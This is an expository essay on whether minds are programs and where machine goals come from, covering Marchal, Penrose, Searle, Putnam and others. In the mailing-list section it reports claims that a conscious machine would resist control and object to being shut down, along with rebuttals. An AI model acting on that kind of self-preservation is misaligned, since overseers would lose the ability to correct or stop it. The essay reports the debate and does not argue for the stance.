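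In 1972 the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected that a Turing machine is in only one state at a time, while a person can be hungry, jealous and curious at once. Giving every combination of just 30 independent yes-or-no conditions its own state would require 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, and no single state would be hunger. Putnam later gave up the idea that mental states are states of a machine table. Many functionalists now treat a preference as a part of the program with a certain causal role, which still makes it a feature of a particular program.

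### Drives in the conscious Turing machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum attribute motives to a competition among processors. Their conscious Turing machine has millions of specialised processors and a small stage that holds one item at a time, rather than the tape and head of Turing's own machines. They took the idea from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared consciousness to a theatre. At each step, every processor submits an item with a weight. The size of the weight represents the item's importance, and its sign shows whether the news is good or bad. The items compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all the processors. The Blums define conscious awareness as the processors' reception of this broadcast.

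Chance decides each match. An item of strength 8 beats one of strength 2 eight times in ten, and takes their combined strength of 10 into the next round. If the other pair have strengths of 4 and 2, the first item wins the tournament with a probability of 8/10 × 10/16, or 1/2, which is also its share of the total strength, 8 out of 16. An item's starting position therefore doesn't affect its chance of winning.

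The machine also has a disposition, a number d between −1 and 1. An item of weight w has a strength equal to the size of w plus d × w, so a positive d favours good news. Suppose there are only two items, a low-fuel warning with a weight of −8 and a pleasant tune with a weight of 4:

| Disposition | Strength of warning | Strength of tune | Chance that the warning wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 | 2 | 86% |
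| 0 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The drives come from processors that the designers build in, and no central part of the machine decides what to pursue. When fuel runs low, a fuel gauge submits an item with a large negative weight. If that item wins, every processor receives it, and any that can help find fuel may act. Refuelling produces an item with a positive weight. The processors adjust their weights as they learn, so the machine can acquire new drives, but it starts with gauges and positive or negative signs that the designers chose.

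In *Addressing Kevin Mitchell's Questions From the Perspective of Conscious Turing Machine Robots*, the Blums limit these claims to robots with this kind of brain, and don't say whether a worm is conscious. They attribute consciousness to the machine's architecture and inner workings, not to its computing power. A universal machine can simulate both, but has no fuel gauge or stage of its own.

### Marchal's three assumptions

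Marchal draws much stranger conclusions from computationalism, which he calls mechanism. He does not defend it. As Marchal (2023) explains in *The Amoeba’s Secret*, he takes it as a hypothesis and works out what follows. It has three parts:

1. There is some level of detail at which a digital replacement for your brain would leave your experience unchanged. Someone who believes this would say yes to a doctor offering such a replacement.
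2. The Church–Turing thesis is true, so every universal machine can imitate every other exactly, apart from speed.
3. Statements of arithmetic, including statements that a certain program will halt, are true or false independently of us and of any physical universe.

The first assumption is weaker than it looks. The right level might be nerve cells or something much finer, and nobody can be certain that a doctor has chosen correctly. Marchal even allows the "brain" to be replaced to be the whole Milky Way, as long as a program can imitate it.

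### From teleportation to the universal dovetailer

Marchal's argument has eight steps. In the first, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller at the right level of detail, destroys the original, and sends the description to Helsinki, where another machine builds a copy. Marchal argues that if the traveller can survive having their brain replaced with a digital one, they can survive this too.

The second step adds a delay of a year before the copy is built. The traveller carries a diary, which the machines also scan and copy. An outside observer will record the delay, but the traveller can't record it in the diary, because the traveller doesn't experience it and has no window to look out of. Marchal calls the diary's contents the first-person view and the observer's record the third-person view.

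In the third step, the machines build two copies of the traveller, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Before leaving Brussels, the traveller can predict everything the outside observer will see. But in their diaries, one copy will record arriving in Washington and the other in Moscow, and neither will record being in both. The traveller can't know which of these experiences to expect, although nothing in the experiment happens by chance. Marchal suggests a probability of 1/2 for each city, mainly to keep the presentation simple.

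Repeating the experiment shows why this feels like chance. If every copy returns to Brussels and goes through the machine again, ten rounds produce 1,024 diaries. Only one contains ten arrivals in Washington, while 672 contain four, five or six, so most of the diaries look much like records of coin tosses.

The fourth step delays the copy in one city. Since no diary can record the delay, Marchal concludes that the probabilities stay the same. In the fifth step, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without destroying the original, and a copy appears in Amsterdam. This is a duplication in which one "copy" arrives in Brussels immediately, so the traveller should still give each city a probability of 1/2. Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive, because in Brussels it seems that somebody has only taken a very detailed picture.

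In the sixth step, a computer simulates the traveller and the destination. A good enough simulation of Moscow will seem like Moscow for a while, so the traveller must also consider the possibility of simulated copies when making predictions.

In the seventh step, Marchal supposes that the universal dovetailer runs forever somewhere in our universe. It will then reach your present state of mind infinitely often, with many different continuations. Each program waits longer and longer for its next turn, but according to the second step, the minds in those programs can't notice the wait. If you drop a pen, what you should expect to see depends on all these continuations together. Marchal concludes that physics must be a matter of how common the different continuations are.

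One can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the universe is too small to run much of the dovetailer. The eighth step is meant to answer this objection by showing that the computations need no physical universe. Marchal (2008), in *MGA 2*, imagines Alice, who has an artificial brain made of logic gates and is dreaming. The gates fail one by one, but signals from a film of an earlier run replace those the broken gates would have sent. The working gates receive the same signals as before, so it is hard to say when the dream would end, yet eventually no gates are working and only the film is left.

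Marchal finds it absurd that showing a film could produce a dream. A natural reply is that a working gate, unlike the film, would have responded correctly to a different signal. But the philosopher Tim Maudlin showed in 1989 that one can add machinery that would handle different signals but stays idle because none arrive. If the reply were right, consciousness would depend on parts that do nothing. Marchal concludes that experience belongs to the abstract computation, and that our belief in a material world must come from the computations that pass through our present state.

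On this account, exploration has no motive and never stops. The dovetailer doesn't test or rank its results, and in the eighth step nobody has to start it, because the computations exist in arithmetic as the prime numbers do. The minds in those computations do have motives, and some die or achieve what they wanted. If the traveller badly wants to see Moscow and is copied to both Moscow and Washington, both copies will want to see Moscow, and the one in Washington will be disappointed.

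### What an unprogrammed machine would want

Marchal has argued about these ideas for many years on the Everything List, a mailing list. In Philip Thrift's 2018 thread *Towards Conscious AI Systems*, Marchal describes an unprogrammed universal machine, which he calls "virgin". He thinks this machine is already conscious, that a brain only filters this consciousness, and that different inputs and memories then divide it into different people, as the traveller is divided between Washington and Moscow. He has called the unprogrammed machine "maximally conscious", and thinks that limiting it to any narrower use deludes it.

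These posts attribute consciousness to the machine, but no goal. The closest thing to an inclination is resistance to control. Marchal considers universality incompatible with security, and expects that children and machines would become conscious even faster if we tried to stop them thinking. He describes this as a natural reaction of all universal entities, but universality by itself doesn't imply it. For example, the universal machine V, which prints primes on a blank tape, would go on printing them.

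Others on the list disagreed about whether a conscious machine would necessarily have wishes. Thrift thought a fully conscious machine would want to live and would object to being shut down. John Clark answered that it would be trivially easy to program a machine to scream "Don't turn me off!" Brent Meeker asked why a conscious machine should mind, since people go to sleep every night, and said that evolution had shaped our basic drives.

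### Whether computation needs hardware

Clark accepts Marchal's first assumption. He thinks he has already survived a brain transplant, because the atoms in his brain are not the ones that were there a year ago. But he denies that arithmetic can compute anything. In the thread *Observation versus assumption* (Clark, 2019), he grants that a textbook may describe a computation correctly, but says that Intel makes its computers out of silicon and that nobody has ever calculated 2 + 2 without matter that obeys the laws of physics.

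Marchal answers that Clark is confusing computers with physical computers. He says a Turing machine is a set of rules of four symbols each, and the tape is only a teaching aid. Logicians have shown how to define every step of a computation as a relation between whole numbers. If the third assumption is correct, these relations hold whether or not anyone builds anything. Clark replies that rules on a page never change, while a computer does. He also points out that if a program imitating Windows crashes, the computer running it is unaffected, but the program can't run without the computer.

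Much of this dispute arises because Clark uses "compute" for a physical event, while Marchal also uses it for a fact of arithmetic. It is a fact of arithmetic that 3 + 4 = 7 and that the adding machine gets this answer in 12 steps. Clark is right that neither fact prints a 7, but Marchal asks whether an experience needs a physical event like printing. In *A universe where everything exists?*, a thread that Mindey I. began in 2020, Marchal asks what matter could contribute to make some computations more real than others. If matter contributes something that no program can imitate, he sees no reason to trust the doctor's digital brain.

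A materialist can answer that matter makes it the case that something is running the program, rather than adding another detail to the program. The doctor's device is also made of matter, so it meets this requirement. Marchal's eighth step is supposed to rule this answer out, but it depends on the claim that idle parts can't make a difference. Whether Alice's brain could have responded to a different signal is a physical fact about that brain even if no such signal arrives, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

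Bruce Kellett raised a different objection in Thrift's thread. Marchal thinks his duplications resemble the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some world. But Kellett said that whole worlds divide in that interpretation, so no outside observer can take the third-person view. Marchal replied that a person studying the equations could take that view, and that people who are duplicated together share the same uncertainty. He also objected to Kellett's appeal to "the real world", because the nature of the real world was part of the question.

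The probabilities are also a problem. With two copies, 1/2 is a natural choice, but the dovetailer runs infinitely many continuations of each state. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, but we can list them all so that only one in every ten is even, so the proportion depends on the order. The order in which the dovetailer reaches the copies can't determine the probabilities, because by the fourth step of Marchal's argument, delays make no difference to what the traveller should expect. Marchal agrees that the right measure is hard to define.

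Marchal's way around this is to study what a machine can prove about itself and derive from that a logic of observable facts. He considers the resemblance between this logic and the logic of quantum mechanics a partial confirmation. Calculating a quantity such as the electron's mass would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has done so this way. Marchal himself says that a reader convinced that matter is fundamental can take the whole argument as a refutation of mechanism.

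### What a consistent machine cannot prove

The study of what machines can prove about themselves began with the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove some truths, including its own consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It adds that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be little comfort, because an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency.

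*Lobian Machine* (Marchal, 2005) describes machines that can prove a statement about this limit: "if I am consistent, then I cannot prove that I am consistent". Such a machine can't prove the "if" part, that it is consistent, unless it is inconsistent.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (not the Lucas who traced the origins of the halting problem) used Gödel's result to argue against mechanism in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Suppose someone claims that a machine is a complete model of a human mind. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true statement that it can never prove. Lucas would find this statement and see that it is true. The machine's supporters can add the statement as an axiom, but this produces a different machine, with a new statement that it can't prove. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of a mind.

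### Penrose's argument, step by step

The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a version about halting in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He supposes that a program A contains all the methods mathematicians have for showing that a computation never halts. Given the number of a program q and an input n, A halts if it establishes that q never halts on n, and otherwise runs forever. He also supposes that A is sound, meaning it never makes a mistake.

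1. If A halts on q and n, then program q never halts on input n. This is what it means for A to be sound.
2. Now let A examine each program running on its own number. If A halts on n and n, then program n never halts on input n.
3. In this case A needs only one number, n. A program that takes n and does what A does on n and n must be somewhere on the list of all programs. Call it program k.
4. Run program k on its own number. This does exactly what A does on k and k.
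5. If this run halted, then A would have halted on k and k, and by step 2 program k would never halt on k. The run would both halt and not halt, so it can't halt.
6. Program k therefore never halts on k, and A can never establish this. But anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and see that it is true.

For a simple example, let A check whether a program's table contains a halting rule. If there is none, the program can never halt, so A halts. If there is one, A runs forever. Program k halts when run on the alternating program, so its table must contain a halting rule. It therefore runs forever when run on itself. We can see that it does, but this A can't establish it. A better A could, but it would have a different k, and it couldn't establish that this new k runs forever when run on itself.

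Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound program to find out what is true. He then argued that mathematical understanding is not computation of any kind, and that the brain must rely on an undiscovered physical process that no program can imitate. The six steps are correct. The disagreement is about whether mathematicians know their own methods are sound.

### Machines that make mistakes

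Turing answered an argument of this kind before Lucas or Penrose published theirs. In a 1947 lecture, he said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent". In *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that the argument from Gödel depends on the machine making no mistakes, and that intelligence does not require this.

The theorem does not stop a fallible program from stating any particular truth. For example, a program might report that any computation still running after 1,000 steps will never halt. It would be right about program k running on k, but wrong about the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and may believe the right answer without having a method that is always right.

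Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he was interested in what they can establish beyond doubt after checking. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because a machine can also check its work, and neither people nor machines have a guarantee that checking will eventually remove every mistake.

In 1950 Turing added that the theorem lets us feel superior to only one machine at a time. Someone may be able to answer a question that defeats a given machine, but a cleverer machine might answer it too. He also pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

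The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but this hardly shows that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

### Knowing that you are right

Putnam objected to the argument from Gödel in 1960, a year before Lucas published his paper. Suppose someone proposes a machine T as a model of Putnam's mind. Putnam can prove that if T is consistent, then a certain statement is true even though T can't prove it. But T can prove this conditional too. To do better than T, Putnam would have to prove that T is consistent, which he probably can't do if T is as complicated as a person.

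We have good reasons to trust some simple systems. Most mathematicians believe that the axioms of ZF are consistent, and so that the 748-state machine that looks for a contradiction in them will never halt. They believe this because they understand the axioms and because decades of use have produced no contradiction. These reasons don't help us trust an enormous program copied from somebody's brain. In a 1994 review of Penrose's second book, Putnam pointed out that such a program might be sound but too complex for anyone to recognise as sound.

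Marchal uses a puzzle from the logician Raymond Smullyan that shows how odd it would be to know that one is always right. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

If the native is a knave, the statement is false, so at some point the visitor will believe that a knave is a knight. A visitor whose beliefs are all true can't make this mistake, so the native must be a knight, and the visitor will never believe it. We can work this out from outside the puzzle. But if the visitor believed that all their beliefs were true, they could follow the same reasoning and conclude that the native was a knight. That would make the native's statement false and the visitor wrong. So a visitor who reasons well and is always right can't believe that they are always right.

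This problem arises for machines even without the island. For any property that a suitable machine can express, one can write a sentence that amounts to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. One such sentence amounts to "the machine will never believe this sentence".

The puzzle is a problem for Penrose because it arises whether or not the visitor is a machine. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers similarly criticized a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, in which Penrose derived a contradiction from assuming that he was a certain machine and knew that he was sound. Chalmers replied that believing in one's own soundness was enough to produce the contradiction, so it was no evidence against being a machine.

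The logician Solomon Feferman studied what else someone who accepts a system of axioms should accept. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic, for example, should also accept that they are consistent. Adding this as a new axiom gives a stronger system, which the same person should also accept as consistent, and so on. A program can add these axioms too. The process can continue beyond infinitely many stages, but then the stages need labels. No program can recognise every label that is safe to use, and nobody has shown that people can either.

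In his 1995 critique of Penrose, Feferman also found technical errors, which Penrose acknowledged but considered harmless to his conclusion. Feferman thought that mathematicians find proofs through examples, analogies and intuition, rather than working like theorem-proving programs, so we could learn little about how they think from a theorem about formal systems.

According to Marchal, no logician he knows of has found the arguments of Lucas and Penrose convincing. Logicians do agree, he says, that if we are consistent machines, we can't know which machine we are. This conclusion needs qualifying, because a brain scan might one day give someone a printout of their own program, and they might have good evidence that it was accurate. But they couldn't prove by their own methods that everything the program would ever accept was true.

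### Gödel's either-or

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve. He expected the unsolvable problems to include some about whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Later work showed that each halting question is equivalent to a question of this kind. So if our mathematical abilities are those of a machine, there is a program that runs forever, but no human could prove that it does.

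If a program can produce exactly the statements of arithmetic that people could in principle prove, and all of those statements are true, then by Gödel's theorem there is another true statement that people could never prove. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that any such program exists.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, partly because he found it hard to accept that people could ask questions they could never answer by reason, but he did not claim that his theorem proved this. His either-or claim depends on what "in principle" means. Any real mathematician proves only a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a program can print any finite list. The claim is therefore about an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, and it isn't obvious that there is a fact about what this person could prove.

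The debate continues in a journal issue from the Polish Semiotic Society (Polskie Towarzystwo Semiotyczne), which includes Arnon Avron's paper on the "problematic nature" of such disjunctions. In another paper, Jeff Buechner replies to Lucas, Penrose and Putnam. In the 1980s, Putnam used Gödel's theorem against the functionalism he had helped to create, arguing that if some program completely described our ability to justify beliefs, we could never be justified in believing that it did.

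### A mathematician with no preferences

If Penrose were right, no program could do everything a mathematician does. It might then be impossible to fully program a motive that depends on mathematical insight, such as wanting to prove something because one sees that it must be true. But Penrose's argument is about recognising truths, which is different from wanting something.

Suppose somebody connects U to a box that correctly answers any question about halting. The combination can settle questions that no Turing machine can, because no program can answer every halting question. On a blank tape, it still does whatever its table specifies, which may not include consulting the box. The box answers the questions it receives, and nothing in it favors one question over another. Wanting something doesn't require the ability to prove anything either, since a hungry baby wants milk but can't prove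 anything.

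## Objections that minds are not programs and do not get their goals from one

The argument from Gödel is about what mathematicians can prove. Most other objections to computationalism start from more ordinary facts. People keep thinking after they have answered a question, they know what their words mean, they have to eat, and they regard their choices as their own. Critics have used each fact to argue that a mind is not a program, or that no program could give a mind its goals.

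### Minds that never finish

Gershenson (2011), in *Are Minds Computable?*, argues that a universal Turing machine can't compute a mind, for two reasons. The machine is closed, because its program and initial input determine everything that follows, while a mind receives new information all the time. The machine also delivers its output only when it halts, but a mind doesn't stop after working out one result. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* raises a similar objection, comparing a Turing machine to the batch processing of early computers, in which an operator fed in a stack of cards and later collected a printout.

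Herbert Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel (2023), in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, illustrate the difference with a pocket calculator and a steam engine. To multiply 6 by 5, the calculator converts them to 110 and 101, goes through a series of steps, and shows 30. The answer would be the same if each step took a week. A steam engine's governor has no final answer to reach. It keeps adjusting a valve according to the rule

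rate at which the valve opens = K × (desired speed − actual speed)

If K is 0.002 and the engine runs 10 revolutions a minute too slowly, the valve opens by 2 per cent of its range each second. The correction changes when the load changes, and in the governor the timing matters. Jaeger and his co-authors call the calculator's way of working algorithmic and the governor's cybernetic. They think brains mostly work like the governor. Someone walking from the kitchen table to the refrigerator turns many signals from the senses into signals to hundreds of muscles, usually without logical reasoning.

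Sloman (2002) points out in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* that computers descend from machines that automated physical processes as well as from machines that did abstract operations such as arithmetic. Babbage's Analytical Engine, for example, was a calculator that took its punched cards from the weaving loom. Sloman concludes that Turing machines have little to do with artificial intelligence. This may be true of the field's history, but that history doesn't determine what a program can do.

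Halting is the easier complaint to answer. Turing's machines of 1936 were meant to print digits forever, and Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, points out that programmers often write programs that never end, for example to control air traffic or nuclear reactors. Unforeseen input is no obstacle either. A short program can do the governor's job:

```
repeat ten times a second, without end:
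    read the engine's speed
    move the valve by K × (desired speed − actual speed) / 10
```

The programmer doesn't need to know what speeds this program will read. Copeland describes a Turing machine that works the same way, with input lines that overwrite a particular square with each new digit. Gershenson accepts that ordinary computers can already take input as they run, so his objection is a reason to change the programs, not the hardware. Herbert Jaeger and his co-authors accept that their division is not clear-cut, and that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose equations we know.

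Gershenson is still right that an open machine can produce things that a closed one can't. Suppose a program only copies down the results of endless coin tosses. With probability 1, the sequence it prints is not computable, so no closed machine could print it. The program is trivial, and the sequence is uncomputable only because of the coin tosses. If minds are programs with open input, a full account of what somebody wants may likewise have to include what has happened to them.

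Computationalists also can't show that a system computes just by simulating it. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, think most people would deny that an engine's governor computes anything. Its valve opens when the engine slows down because of how the governor is built. We can model the governor with a program, but that doesn't make it a computer, and the same could be true of a brain.

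### The man with the rule book

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. But he doesn't understand a word, and he still wouldn't if he learned the book by heart. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

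If this is right, it should apply to wanting too. The rules might lead the man to write the Chinese for "I would like some tea", but that would not show that anyone in the room wanted tea.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, supports this reply with the theory of computation. The man plays the role of the universal machine U. When U runs another machine's program, two computations take place in the same hardware. One is looking up and carrying out rules, and the other is whatever the rules describe. When a computer runs a calculator program, for example, it is interpreting instructions, and at the same time a calculator is adding. Yee considers neither computation more real than the other. The man can report on the first, which is his own work, but his ignorance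 of Chinese is no evidence about the second, even if he has memorized the rule book.

Yee recognises that this only makes it possible that something in the room understands Chinese. To show that something does, one would have to accept the conversation as a test of understanding, or find out whether the second computation does what a Chinese speaker's brain does.

Yee also argues that Searle's conclusion would not apply to most Turing machines, because few of them are universal. This argument is weaker than it seems, because if another machine understands Chinese, U can run its program. Anyone who thinks the understanding then disappears has to explain why.

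### A stone that runs every program

Another of Putnam's arguments against functionalism doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system, such as a stone, implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. An open system is one exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity.

Suppose a stone lies in the sun for eight seconds. Its atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so we can number its physical conditions from 1 to 8, one for each second. Let q1 mean "condition 1 or 5", q2 "condition 2 or 6", q3 "condition 3 or 7", and q4 "condition 4 or 8". The stone then goes through q1, q2, q3 and q4 twice, just as the program that prints alternating 0s and 1s does. Under other definitions, the stone would spend the same eight seconds going through the states of an animal looking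 for food. If this is all it takes to run a program, the stone runs the animal's program too, so running that program can't be what makes the animal hungry.

Putnam claimed that any system with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with inputs and outputs that would produce that behaviour. If so, functionalists could no longer say that what happens inside the system makes a difference.

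The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's definitions cover only what actually happened. A system runs a program only if it would also have taken the right steps from other states and with other inputs. In the table for the simple animal, state A leads to eating if there is food and to searching if there isn't. The stone has only one history, and nothing about its condition in the third second determines what it would have done if there had been food.

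Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs. Anything that contains a clock and a dial can meet it, because the dial can record the automaton's supposed starting state and the clock can record the time since then. He therefore also required the physical system to match the program's structure. A real program's state has many parts, such as the symbols on different squares of the tape. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies. If the state has 100 parts that can each be 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible states. The correspondence must hold for all of them, including the vast majority that never occur. Engineers build laptops to meet this condition, but there is no reason to think that a stone meets it.

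This answer depends on things that would have happened but didn't. In Marchal's argument about Alice's dream, parts that stay idle can make no difference to experience, so anyone who accepts that argument can't use this answer to explain which systems have experiences.

### Software and its interpreter

A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, and Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks theories of artificial intelligence have neglected this. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) compares the idea of a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes's belief that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett calls the modern version computational dualism.

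The main example is AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises any reward signal. AIXI assigns a higher probability to an environment if a shorter program generates it, and the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors if an agent only predicts a sequence, but the choice of machine can be decisive for an agent that acts.

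Suppose an agent could be in only two environments, one good and one bad. In both, staying indoors earns a reward of 0.1 per step. Going outside earns 1 per step from then on in the good environment and nothing ever again in the bad one. On one universal machine, the bad environment has a program of 1 bit and the good one a program of 20 bits. The agent then gives the good environment a probability of about 1 in 524,000, so it stays indoors. Both environments look the same from there, so it never learns which one it is in. On another universal machine the lengths are reversed, and the same agent goes outside at once. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that this kind of dependence undermines every sense in which AIXI had been considered optimal. Bennett concludes that no claim about the intelligence of software by itself can be objective.

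Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, takes this further and treats hardware as one more layer, which the laws of physics interpret. Among the rules that fit the examples, Bennett recommends that a learner prefer the one that excludes the fewest possibilities rather than the shortest one. In experiments, learners that did this generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of learners that preferred short rules.

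The blue-minimising robot is a simpler case of the same problem. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot runs the same program but fires at yellow objects. So we can't tell what a program aims at without knowing which camera and laser it controls. But the robot and its lens form a single physical system, and there is no doubt about what that system fires at. A computationalist can likewise say that the mind belongs to the whole running system. Bennett's alternative also describes everything, including the environment, in computational terms. The charge of dualism therefore counts against the view that minds are software alone, but not against most of computationalism.

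### Goals that come from staying alive

A more radical objection is that no computation could give anything goals of its own. Johannes Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) base this on a problem every organism must solve, which they describe in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. An organism's surroundings have an indefinite number of features, and it must pick out the few that matter before it can apply any rule. Which features matter depends on the organism. For a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is like a thick syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body.

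Some critics argue that an algorithm works only with symbols and operations that somebody has already defined. To search for the features that matter, it would need a list of candidates. Drawing up that list would take another search, with its own list, and so on without end. The features that matter in different situations also share no property that a program could look for.

Organisms act because they want something. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues think that goals begin with self-manufacture, and that a system with nothing to lose has no reason to act. A living cell makes enzymes, which help to make the rest of the cell, including its membrane and more enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies. A candle flame also sustains itself for a time, but it doesn't make its own wax. Sugar keeps a bacterium's cycle going, so it is good for the bacterium, while a toxin is bad for it. The bacterium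 swims towards sugar and away from toxins without any thought, following habits that evolved through its ancestors' successes and failures.

They also argue that no algorithm can fully capture agency or cognition. They base this on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's argument that no algorithm can fully capture a circle of processes like the cell's, in which each process depends on the others and none could have started alone. A program might imitate an organism in many respects, but it would always leave something out. Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, therefore denies that artificial "agents" are or will be proper agents.

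The argument about endless searches would apply to bacteria as well as programs. A bacterium avoids the regress without completing any search, because evolution has given it receptors for certain chemicals and habits for responding to them. Evolution or training could do the same for a program. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments of 2025 received bug reports in ordinary English about software that typically had thousands of files. Usually only one or two files needed changing, and nobody told the agents which ones, yet the best agent fixed half of the bugs. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues hold that even a system that learns without supervision works inside a frame that its programmers supplied. But a bacterium's receptors are also a frame, and a much narrower one. The experiments are not evidence against their point about goals, since nothing suggests that the agent cared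 whether the software worked.

Rosen's claim is also disputed. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote his circle of mutually dependent processes as an expression in the lambda calculus, the system Church used in 1936 to define computability. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate the circle, although they allowed that life might involve more than the circle. A simulation can avoid the problem of which process came first by starting with all of them in place. A new cell does much the same, because it inherits working parts from its parent.

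Johannes Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's theorem, but a limit on what a formal system can prove doesn't show that any cell does something a program can't reproduce. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, who take non-computational accounts of the mind seriously, point out that undecidability has been proved only in models of physical systems, not in nature, because every proof relies on something infinite. A blogger reviewing *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper considers only the classical notion of computation, and suggests that less conventional machines might solve the problem of relevance.

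It would help to test the argument on artificial systems that maintain themselves. The nearest examples are all incomplete:

- In 1974 Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a minimal cell on a grid. A catalyst turns particles into links, which join up to form a wall around it. Links decay from time to time, but the wall lets particles in and keeps spare links from getting out, so there is usually one available to close a gap. The cell repairs its wall, but nothing in it makes the catalyst.
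- Gershenson mentions a robot built by Josh Bongard and colleagues in 2006. It works out the shape of its own body by moving, and finds a new way to walk after losing part of a leg. It can't replace the leg.
- In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues describe robots made of magnetic bars that can take in further bars. One robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. People had made the bars.

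The self-copying strings in Google's soup fall short as well, because they depend on a loop that they did not make.

Suppose engineers built a robot that made all its own parts under the control of a program, and that would fall apart if it stopped making them. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues might reasonably say that it was alive, and that its goals came from making itself rather than from its program. But the important difference would then be between things that maintain themselves and things that don't, and a machine running an algorithm could be either kind. If they instead insisted that the robot was only imitating an organism, they would need a reason other than self-maintenance.

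The goal of staying alive also doesn't fully explain what people want. A hunger striker, for example, acts against the most basic goal this account gives her. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues expect more complicated goals to emerge at higher levels of organisation, but they call their ideas about those levels speculative.

### Predicting what John will cook

Even if a machine has goals, one can object that its choices belong to whoever wrote the program. In *Free Agency and Determinism*, the physicists Krumm and Müller (2023) discuss this using the example of a cook called John, who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates the night and the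 morning. When they open the safe, they find that the computer correctly predicted he would make the omelette. They might then tell John that his feelings that morning had nothing to do with his choice, because the result in the safe depended only on the scan from the night before.

Krumm and Müller think that this would be a mistake if the simulation had to contain some counterpart of John's memories of his wife. In that case, nobody could predict the omelette without going through those thoughts, and the safe would have contained another John. If the computer could predict the omelette by an unrelated method, John would have more reason to worry.

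Earlier writers had focused on how long prediction takes. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, suggested that no method can find out what people will do more quickly than following every step. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that no general method can predict every decision as fast as the decider makes it. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that Wolfram's argument explains why people seem free but leaves open whether they are. Krumm and Müller disregard the speed of prediction. They call a machine T the computational source of its outputs if, for most inputs, every universal machine that reproduces those outputs must go through copies of T's successive states in some encoded form.

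The adding machine would probably fail this test. A computer could recognise its table and add 3 and 4 in binary, without filling the gap between two rows of 1s. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that computes an enormous prime number and then halts without printing anything. A universal machine that recognises this program can halt immediately, since there is nothing to print. Krumm and Müller therefore conjecture only that a large class of machines are the source of their own outputs, and they don't yet have an exact description of this class.

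They do show that the universal machines in textbooks work as the conjecture requires. One can read each state of the simulated machine directly from the tape, as in the running record that Turing's U keeps. But the conjecture covers every possible universal machine, so it needs an exact definition of "in some encoded form", which is difficult to give.

If we allowed any decoding that a total program can carry out, a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would qualify as simulating every other machine. The decoder could read the count, say 500, and run the simulated machine T for 500 steps itself. Krumm and Müller prove that this happens even if the decoder's running time can grow at most in proportion to the amount of data it reads. Putnam's stone had the same defect, since the person who chose the labels did all the computation.

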